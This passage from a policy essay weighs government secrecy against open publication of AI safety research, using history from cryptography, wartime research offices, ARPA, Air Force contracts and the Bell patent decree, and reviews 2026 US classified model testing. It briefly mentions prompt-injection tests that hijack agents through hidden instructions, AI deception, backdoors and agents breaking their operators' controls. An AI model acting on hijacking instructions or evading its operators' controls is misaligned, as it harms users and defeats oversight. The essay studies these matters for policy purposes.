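Open research exposed bad ideas as well as spreading good ones. In 1978, Merkle and Hellman published another public-key method, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. By the mid-1990s, methods that had survived such attacks were protecting web payments. The NSA also came to rely on open work. In 2001, after a public competition, the US government adopted a cipher by two Belgian researchers as its standard, and in 2003 the NSA allowed agencies to use it for top secret information.

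Secret research helped the public too. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it but kept the method secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990. Users of the standard had therefore been protected for years against an attack they didn't know about. Other designers didn't know to defend against it, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be vulnerable. A government could similarly fix a safety problem in its own AI model and leave other developers unaware of it.

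This case is famous because open research succeeded, so it can't show how often publication is worth the risk. Strong ciphers also protect criminals and foreign governments. The NSA probably lost some intelligence as a result, but outsiders can't measure how much because the evidence is secret.

### Directive 189 and its limits

The cryptography dispute was part of a wider one over whether American universities were leaking technology to the Soviet Union. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities or open publication.

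President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, an agency must classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the money. This rule discourages agencies from funding unclassified research while forbidding researchers to discuss it. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had begun in 1976.

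The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't apply to research that an AI company funds and keeps private, which includes much of the interpretability work on frontier models. The directive also requires agencies to review their grants periodically, so they can classify a project after it has begun.

A further exception allows restrictions on unclassified research under "applicable U.S. Statutes." *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole. A memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive emphasized that agencies could still use existing laws to control unclassified information, and did not mention a need for caution. Export control law, which the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, could be one such statute.

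A president can also change the policy without Congress. In 2001, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice promised that it would remain in effect, but only while the administration reviewed its export controls (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*).

### When secrecy may be worth the cost

Some knowledge is dangerous enough to justify these losses. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded fellow physicists at Columbia University not to publish measurements suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists concluded from misleading measurements of their own that it wouldn't, and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German program. If it did, secrecy helped by keeping from the Germans results that would have corrected their mistake. In AI, the argument for secrecy is stronger for instructions on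 defeating a model's safeguards than for methods of detecting deception.

A secret program may also pay for work that nobody else would. Few academics studied cryptography before the 1970s, while intelligence agencies employed many mathematicians to study it. If a government will fund some safety research only in secret, the alternative may be no research at all, so comparing the project with an open version would be misleading. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) did much of its work in secret, and outsiders still gained a great deal from it later.

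#### Delay and lasting secrecy

Those later gains were possible partly because most of the secrecy ended with the war. The cost of a delay depends on how long a result stays useful. If outsiders could have used it equally in every year until it became obsolete:

*share of use lost = years of secrecy ÷ years the result stays useful*

With five years of secrecy, outsiders would lose a quarter of the use of a result that stays useful for 20 years, but five-sixths of the use of one that stays useful for six. They would lose all of it if the secrecy lasted longer than the result stayed useful. The formula leaves out delays to later research, so it understates the loss in fields where each result quickly leads to others. A general method for making models honest might still be valuable after five years, but a finding about one particular model probably wouldn't be.

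GCHQ's disclosure in 1997 changed who got credit for public-key cryptography but taught cryptographers very little, because academics had already rediscovered the main ideas and gone well beyond them. The 1945 release, by contrast, came while the inventions were still fairly new and many of the people who understood them were returning to civilian work.

An AI race may have no clear end to prompt such a release. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 partly addresses this problem, since each secrecy order lasts one year unless an agency renews it, and inventors can appeal. Orders have also become much rarer. According to Gross, the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders for 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. But agencies can keep renewing an order as long as they think it necessary, and two cryptographic inventions from World War II stayed secret until 2000.

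## How open AI safety research is under national security review

As of December 2026, the US government keeps some of its AI testing secret and has asked companies to pause some mathematical work that could help break encryption. There is no public sign that it has stopped anyone from publishing alignment or interpretability research. Companies still decide most of what outsiders can learn about such research on frontier models.

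### What companies already kept to themselves

Before this review began, AI companies often published their safety methods but not the models they had used them on. In May 2024, Anthropic described millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that match recognizable ideas, in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, OpenAI reported 16 million in GPT-4. It released its code and the feature-finding tools it had trained for GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, but not the tools for GPT-4, so outsiders could learn the method but couldn't repeat the work on GPT-4. That July, Google DeepMind released hundreds of such tools for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. This let outside researchers do new work on those models, but not on the company's strongest commercial ones.

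Competition was also making companies more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage. This particularly hurt safety research, because a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest places to look for signs of deception. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

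Some developments went the other way. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access. But the same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticized safety claims for still relying entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they had chosen.

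A dispute at OpenAI suggests that contact with evaluators can be sensitive inside a company. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

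Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The government isn't at fault in either account, so the case is evidence about company secrecy, not securitization.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing process (Federal Register, 2026).

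The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as its ability to break into computer systems. The agencies use the benchmark to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

A developer may then ask whether a model it is still working on meets that definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may get the model well after those 30 days end. For example, a company might give officials access on September 1 and partners access on October 1. If the partners then needed a month to fix weaknesses in their own software, the public would wait until November.

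All of this is formally voluntary. Trump's order specifies that section 3 doesn't authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing models. But this restricts officials only when they act under that section. The Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's newest models later in June.

Section 3 covers models and their cyber capabilities, not research papers. It would not require a laboratory that found a new way to detect deception to show the NSA anything before publishing. The agencies are also supposed to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it's unclear who decides what is appropriate. The section's next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. That phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, but Senator Budd's office (2026) read it as covering the sharing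 of assessments too.

### Did the government's testing center stop publishing?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has kept publishing since the order, although several reports suggest otherwise. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause while agencies carried out the order. Later that month, Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, but his letter cites the Journal's story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

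In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, went further and said that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too strong. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps a public list of its releases. The table shows the model evaluations and the main later guidance on NIST's list and related pages.

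| When | What the center released |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models |
| Late 2025 | Evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| *June 2026* | *Executive Order 14409 and the reported instruction to stop* |
| July 2026 | Evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute |
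| August 2026 or later | Release on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| October 2026 | Guidance on incidents involving AI agents, with the NSA and CISA |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users |

There may still have been a short pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but gives the company's market value as of July 17, so the center must have released or revised it later. A gap from early June to mid-July would fit the Wall Street Journal's report. But earlier evaluations were also months apart, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone ordered a pause. The center's director also lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned in July.

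All the evaluations in the table are of Chinese models. The center, then called the AI Safety Institute, published joint tests of American models with its British counterpart in late 2024, but NIST lists none since the center was renamed in 2025. In May 2026, the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, far more than it had published. Most of its results were therefore already private before the order added a classified test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST early access to models did not provide for public transparency either.

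#### What outsiders can learn from the evaluations

The center's evaluations of Chinese models also include results for American models as a comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the Chinese model scored 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%. The center had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this test. These scores measure the same kind of ability as the NSA's classified benchmark, so the government doesn't treat all such results as secret.

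Some findings are useful for making AI agents safer. For example, the center tested whether instructions hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document could make GLM-5.2 work for an attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded, though some of its own automated attacks did better. An outside group can download GLM-5.2 and test it further, but can't repeat the center's exact test because the benchmark is private.

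CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings on censorship, which it included in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August about the reported change. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

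### Rules the public can't read

The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

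Hiding the test questions makes sense because developers could train a model to do well on published questions, and attackers could learn from them which methods worry the NSA. The case for keeping the review procedure secret is much weaker. Outsiders could know who reviews a model, how a company can object and when results reach researchers without learning how to attack anything.

The secrecy could still affect safety research that the order doesn't mention. The framework covers the choice of trusted partners, who get early access to models. The order describes that access as a way to protect critical infrastructure, so an interpretability group might not qualify. But outside testing has continued so far. SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with some of its safeguards off, months after the White House finalized the framework.

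#### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has also brought AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies by creating the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for systems smarter than people. His preference is also why CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

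Officials recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. It now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Neither change has a known effect on alignment research, but intelligence officials are now better placed to restrict such research if they decide it matters to security.

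### The request to pause encryption work

In the strongest reported restriction, the administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on this work. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all three companies agreed to pause.

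A pause goes further than the secrecy orders of World War II, which hid existing inventions. If a company stops the research, nobody learns the result, including people who would use it to design better encryption. In this case the loss may be fairly small. New encryption standards already exist, and OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly on December 5 that the weaknesses their researchers had found did not affect those standards. The NSA also warned the public to upgrade and published instructions earlier than the companies had expected.

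VandeHei also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the review is less voluntary in practice than in the text of the order. But he didn't name the models or identify his sources for this, so we can't tell how many of these cases were already public, such as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

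Work on breaking encryption is not AI safety research in the sense used here, but the government might extend the same kind of private request to safety research. A company that depends on officials' goodwill to release its next model would find it hard to refuse a request to withhold an alignment result, and outsiders might never hear of the request.

### What remains free to publish

On the public evidence, the position at the end of 2026 is roughly this:

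| Material | Who can see or publish it |
|---|---|
| The NSA's cyber benchmark and threshold | Classified; officials may share assessments with some developers and researchers |
| The August testing framework | Unpublished, apart from some released records |
| Government tests of American models | Mostly private, before and after the order |
| Government tests of Chinese models | Partly public |
| Some research on breaking encryption | Companies received a request to pause it |
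| Alignment and interpretability papers | No known federal restriction; employers and funders decide |
| Weights of closed frontier models | Companies decide, subject to export controls |

Research published since June supports the row on alignment and interpretability. Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated alignment researchers and the *TASTE* study of research judgment both appeared in August, and Anthropic's interpretability team explained its change of priorities in December. These examples don't show what companies chose not to publish, with or without official pressure. A better test would compare how many safety papers each company published before and after June, adjusting for the number of researchers, but the order is too recent for that comparison to be very informative.

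The government has also published some safety guidance. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten practices for cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without anyone telling it to. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Anyone may copy the document. It is a better start than the secrecy around nuclear weapon accidents, but following it is voluntary. NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until February 2027.

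Researchers can publish alignment work freely partly because the government's testers pay it little attention. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center will focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its interest in covert behavior is mainly in backdoors in rivals' systems. The freedom to publish could therefore shrink if agencies came to see alignment research as a source of military advantage.

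### The case for classified testing

The best argument for classified testing is that agencies would see less without it. A company may refuse to hand over an unreleased model unless officials promise to protect it, and the order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Officials with clearances can also test models against attack methods that the NSA can't reveal. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to do this for the strongest models. The alternatives look weak, since CAISI is small and the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

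If classified tests find problems that public tests would miss, the developer can fix the model before outsiders use it, so they can benefit without seeing the results. This is like IBM's secret strengthening of the Data Encryption Standard, and it has the same drawback that other developers could still have the flaw without knowing it.

Britain's experience weakens the claim that access requires secrecy. Its AI Security Institute gets early access to American models and still publishes some findings. The institute may keep its most sensitive findings private, and companies may trust it partly because it can't restrict their models the way the US government can. But the United States could probably publish more than it does now without losing access, as it did in late 2024.

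How much secret testing harms safety research depends on what it replaces. Outside researchers lose nothing from a classified cyber test that no public body could have run. They would lose something if CAISI's tests of deception or agent hijacking moved into the NSA, because they already use the published versions. Officials could limit the damage by separating the two kinds of test from the start, as Bell Labs' fault-tree method could be separated from the weak points of the Minuteman missile.

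### Chinese research and open-weight models

US government secrecy matters less if researchers can get useful results and models from elsewhere. The Chinese state supports some safety research, although its total spending is unknown. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so official budgets and plans often don't distinguish keeping a model under control from keeping its answers politically acceptable.

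China's main civilian science funder, the National Natural Science Foundation, has run a program on explainable AI since the early 2020s. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including loss of control. The laboratory also tested recent models against the framework and published the results. In September, a standards committee issued a new version of China's national AI safety framework, which also covers loss of control. These publications are evidence that a state can direct much of its AI industry and still release safety work, though they don't show what the Chinese military or security services fund in secret.

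China may contribute more to open safety research through its open-weight models, several of which are among the strongest. The center judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore study the internals of a model about six months behind OpenAI's. Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom license, according to TechInformed.

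These models are also easier to misuse, because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts. The test gave the model a way into the network and had no active defenders. On average, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of the 32-step attack, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

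Open weights are also an unreliable basis for safety research. A Chinese company can stop releasing them, Beijing can tell it to stop, or Washington can ban their use. A six-month lag behind closed models may also delay research on the behavior that matters most. If a new form of deception appears only in the strongest closed models, outsiders might not be able to study it until an open model develops it too.

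### Scientific and official exchange

The US and Chinese governments have had little exchange on AI risks. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss them in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in February 2025, but China is not among the ten members of the network through which those institutes share testing methods, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The US center studies Chinese models mainly as competitors' products.

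Scientists have had more contact. In April 2025, researchers from the United States and China met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for safety research. In July, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai and called for international limits on dangerous AI behavior. Experts from both countries were also involved in the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The United States declined to back the second report in February 2026, according to TIME, while China supported it.

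These meetings help people find and trust one another's published work, but they produce statements of priorities rather than research results. Most of the research that crosses the border probably does so through ordinary papers, code and model weights. This exchange doesn't require an agreement, so it can continue when official talks fail, unless governments start restricting publication.

### When a safety result also speeds up a rival

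Some safety results make AI more capable. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers in China and elsewhere adopted the method too.

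The risk is lower for results that help people check an AI system without improving it. The participants in Singapore thought rivals could cooperate on risk standards, evaluations and certain ways of verifying claims about AI, because advances in these areas bring little competitive advantage. But a good cyber benchmark gives a developer something to train against, so it would be safer for a state to share its methods of testing agents for deception than a set of difficult hacking problems.

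Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race offers a rough way to weigh the two effects. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning. Its own system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's 40%. If the state's enmity is 0.5, the rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own, and its expected payoff is:

*0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65*

Suppose that publishing a safety result would cut the rival's risk of disaster to 20% but also make the rival more likely to win. Publishing is worthwhile as long as the state's own chance of winning stays above 62.5%, because at 62.5% its payoff is again 0.65. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of enmity.

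| Enmity | Largest acceptable fall in the state's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 7.5 percentage points |
| 0.8 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 1 | None |

The inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out a danger described earlier, that a leader may cut its own precautions when a rival gets closer. It still suggests that even a hostile state could gain by releasing a safety result that gives its rival almost no help in the race. The US government made a similar judgment when it told the world about locks on nuclear weapons but kept the designs secret. Only a state that considered the rival's success as bad as a disaster would have no reason to share.

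Withholding a result is also pointless if the rival already has it or could easily find it. This is often true of research on open-weight models. When American researchers publish a way to reduce deception in Qwen or GLM, Chinese developers can apply it directly, because the models are theirs. American companies would first have to find out whether it works on their own models.

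## Contracts and organizations that changed how much spilled over

A government that pays for research decides whether to keep the results secret, who chooses the topics, who owns the results and who gets the equipment needed to use them. The best evidence that such choices matter comes from the US Air Force, which has run two kinds of research competition side by side. In one it told firms what to build, and in the other it asked them for ideas, but only the second kind clearly led to more invention.

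### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

The Air Force gives small firms research awards through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. A small first award pays for testing an idea, and the firm can then apply for a larger one to build a prototype. In its "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force specified exactly what it wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018, it added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

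Officials had reason to worry about the old approach. In 1976, the largest defense contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defense, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. By 2019 they produced 15% to 40% fewer, judging by patents and how often later patents cited them.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two kinds of award affected the firms that won them. The details below come from the accepted manuscript (2024). Winners tend to be better firms than losers, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of winning. But evaluators scored each proposal, and the available money determined the score needed to win. Firms just above and just below that cutoff should be about equally good, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due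 to the award. The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11 percentage points | None detected |
| Venture capital | +12 points | None detected |
| Any patent | +9 points | Possible fall |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | None detected |
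| Another SBIR award | None detected | Possible rise |

These effects are large. The increase in military contracts, for example, is 69% of the average rate among all firms in the sample. The exact sizes are uncertain, and the evidence that Conventional winners came to depend on repeat awards is fairly weak. Bigger awards can't explain the Open program's success, because its first awards were about $50,000, compared with $150,000 in the Conventional program.

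Open competitions also attracted firms that were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital before. But Open awards still did better when Howell and colleagues accounted for each firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was no longer clear. Under the most conservative assumptions, unmeasured differences between firms could still explain up to about half of the Open awards' advantage in military contracts and venture capital.

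Topic breadth seems to matter even within the Conventional program. Howell and colleagues measured breadth by how much the proposals for each topic differed from one another, using data from 2003 onward. Winning an award on a broader topic had a more positive effect on a firm's patents, including how often later patents cited them, while winning on a narrow topic seemed to reduce patenting. This suggests that a funder can get some of the benefit by loosening its instructions while still choosing the subject.

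#### How far this applies to safety research

Most of the outcomes in the table are benefits to the winning firm, so they aren't strictly spillovers. Citations from other inventors would be a better measure, but the Open program is too new for many to have appeared. About half of the winners' later military contracts came from services other than the Air Force, which suggests some wider benefit within the government. SBIR has no classified projects, so the study can't show what an open call for ideas would achieve inside a secret program.

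Open calls seem to suit alignment because officials don't know which approach will work. But they would probably attract more tools that companies already want, such as software for monitoring AI agents, than proposals for catching failures that no customer has noticed. The Air Force's open calls encouraged firms to adapt something they were already developing for private customers, and the estimated effect on military contracts was larger for firms outside the aerospace and defense industry.

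Venture capital and patents are also poor measures of safety. The best-known winner of an Open award, Anduril, makes military systems and had won at least $756 million in government contracts by the end of 2023. An AI company could have the same success without making anyone safer. Patents could even be harmful, because the owner of a patent on a good way to detect deception could stop competitors from using it. A better test would be whether other developers adopted the winners' methods and had fewer failures as a result.

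A broad topic with a definite aim may therefore suit safety research better than a completely open call. An agency could ask for ways to detect deception that work on several developers' models, and let applicants choose the method. Requiring methods to work on several models would make the results more useful to outsiders, which applicants might otherwise have little reason to care about.

### The wartime research office and the Manhattan Project

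OSRD, the wartime research office, gave its contractors this kind of freedom. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes an office run by civilian scientists, who paid universities and firms to do the research. A typical contract named a problem, set a date for a final report and left the method to the contractor. Many contracts lasted about six months, with an understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Contractors often started work weeks before the contract was signed.

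Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own specialists, the military and allied governments. In medicine, laboratories proposed projects and committees of outside experts graded them. OSRD also paid for competing approaches when nobody knew which would succeed. In 1942, it was supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb.

#### Who owned the results

OSRD's hardest negotiations with companies were about patents. At first, the government wanted to decide who would own any invention made under a contract, and several companies refused to sign. They feared that the government might license an invention to competitors but not to the company that made it. Some of these inventions would have drawn on years of research that the companies had paid for.

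The solution was to give companies the first right to patent what they invented. The government got a free license for defense purposes but failed to get one for all government uses. It kept control of the patents where it had paid for most of the equipment and staff, as at MIT's radar laboratory.

AI companies would probably object in the same way if a contract gave the government control over interpretability methods they had spent years developing. A government could leave ownership with the companies but require them to let anyone use the safety methods it had paid for. OSRD's experience suggests companies would resist even this, though a government that controlled access to chips or large contracts would have more to offer them.

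#### Sharing without publishing

OSRD's medical programs got companies to share research before they were willing to publish it. Several firms were already trying to make synthetic penicillin at their own expense. OSRD signed contracts with them, usually involving no money, mainly to get them to exchange information and license inventions to one another. It also arranged protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise have discouraged competitors from working together.

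The malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals. Companies could submit compounds in confidence, and the program's final survey included information from over 100 firms and institutions. Vannevar Bush, who led OSRD, wanted to disclose more, while the head of the malaria program was more concerned with protecting companies' interests.

AI companies could use similar terms to share failed experiments or cases where a monitor missed dangerous behavior. A trusted body could collect the records in confidence and publish them later, or publish the general pattern without naming anyone. This would help outsiders less than immediate publication, but more than leaving the records inside each company.

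#### What changed when the Army took over

The atomic bomb began as OSRD research. The office signed about 100 contracts for nuclear fission research, much of it at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley. Once a bomb looked possible, the government took control of the contractors' patent rights, and the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on most of the nuclear applications. In May 1943, OSRD handed its fission work to the Army's Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort, and scientists designed the bomb at a closed site in Los Alamos.

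After the war, the government released much less of this work than of OSRD's other research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and their materials secret unless officials decided to release it. But from 1946, a government reactor at Oak Ridge supplied radioactive isotopes to outside hospitals and laboratories, which could use them without knowing how to build a bomb.

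Nobody seems to have measured spillovers from the two organizations in the same way, so comparing them can't show how much the Manhattan Project's closed sites held back civilian research. Any government would have kept a bomb design secret, however it had organized the work. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the evidence about OSRD comes from people who helped run it and had their own views on postwar policy. But the fission program shows how quickly a government can close a field. The work moved from university research under flexible contracts to a military project in less than three years because its results had become militarily valuable, as alignment results might.

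### ARPA's program managers

The United States created DARPA, then called the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958 after Sputnik. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, identifies two main features of its approach: flexible administration, and program managers with a lot of authority to design programs, choose projects and change them as they go. Azoulay and colleagues think this approach works best for research with a practical mission, in young fields that the usual funders serve badly. Alignment fits that description fairly well.

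ARPA's support for university computing is the most famous example. From 1962, J. C. R. Licklider and his successors at ARPA gave large grants to a few university groups, including those at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The researchers could mostly publish their work and had considerable freedom over its details. When they began building the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, they circulated technical proposals in an open series of notes. ARPA later paid the University of California, Berkeley, to add the internet's basic communication rules to its version of the Unix operating system. Many universities received this software with its source code, so they could modify it.

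This is a good example of a defense agency giving outsiders both the knowledge and the tools they needed. But it is weaker evidence about ARPA's general approach than the Air Force study, because it has no comparison group and people remember it for its success. It also depended on officials who wanted an open research community. In 1969, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and ARPA came under pressure to favor work with more immediate military uses.

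Program managers' authority could help or hurt safety research. One manager can start an unusual program without persuading a large committee, as happened with DARPA's work on explaining AI decisions, but the next manager can end it just as easily. A university group that needs ten years to understand how models form goals would therefore take a risk by relying on this funding alone.

DARPA can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual federal contracting rules. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that DARPA's first such agreement gave $4 million to a start-up working with gallium arsenide, a semiconductor. The firm later designed a chip that was extremely fast for its time. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, was also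 an "other transaction".

These agreements leave more terms open to negotiation, including who may use the resulting data. An agency could require a company to publish its safety results. It could also leave that requirement out in exchange for a lower price or a faster start, and an agency in a race would be tempted to do so.

### The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents

In 1956, the US government settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs. The settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners.

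They found a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. In their working paper (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), they estimated that follow-on inventions increased by 17% overall, mainly because of young and small companies. This is fairly strong evidence, because the decree affected many patents at once for legal reasons that had little to do with how promising each one was. It is stronger than the evidence about OSRD's contracts or ARPA's grants, but less directly relevant to a state research program, since Bell was a private company.

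The lack of a lasting effect in telecommunications probably reflects Bell's power in that market. Bell bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturer, and the settlement let it keep doing so. Competitors could use Bell's patents for free but still had few customers, a problem that electronics firms using the same inventions in other industries did not face.

The case also shows that publishing a result doesn't in itself give others permission to use it. Anyone could read Bell's patents before the 1956 decree, which made them free to use.

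Patents are seldom the main obstacle to AI safety research. A researcher who wants to study deception in a closed model usually lacks the model, the code or the details of an unpublished experiment, and free patent licenses would do little to provide them. The nearest equivalent of the decree would be an order to release existing safety tools and give outside researchers access to the models those tools work on. If the order covered only the tools, most of the benefit might appear outside frontier AI, for example in software that checks medical or industrial systems.

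Requiring companies to open only their past results may also do less harm to future research than a permanent rule would. An order that a company did not expect can't reduce the research it has already done. But if the company expects that it must give away every later result, it may do less safety work or describe some of that work as ordinary product development. A government could avoid part of this problem by asking companies to open their existing safety methods once, as a condition of joining a state partnership, and by paying for new ones.

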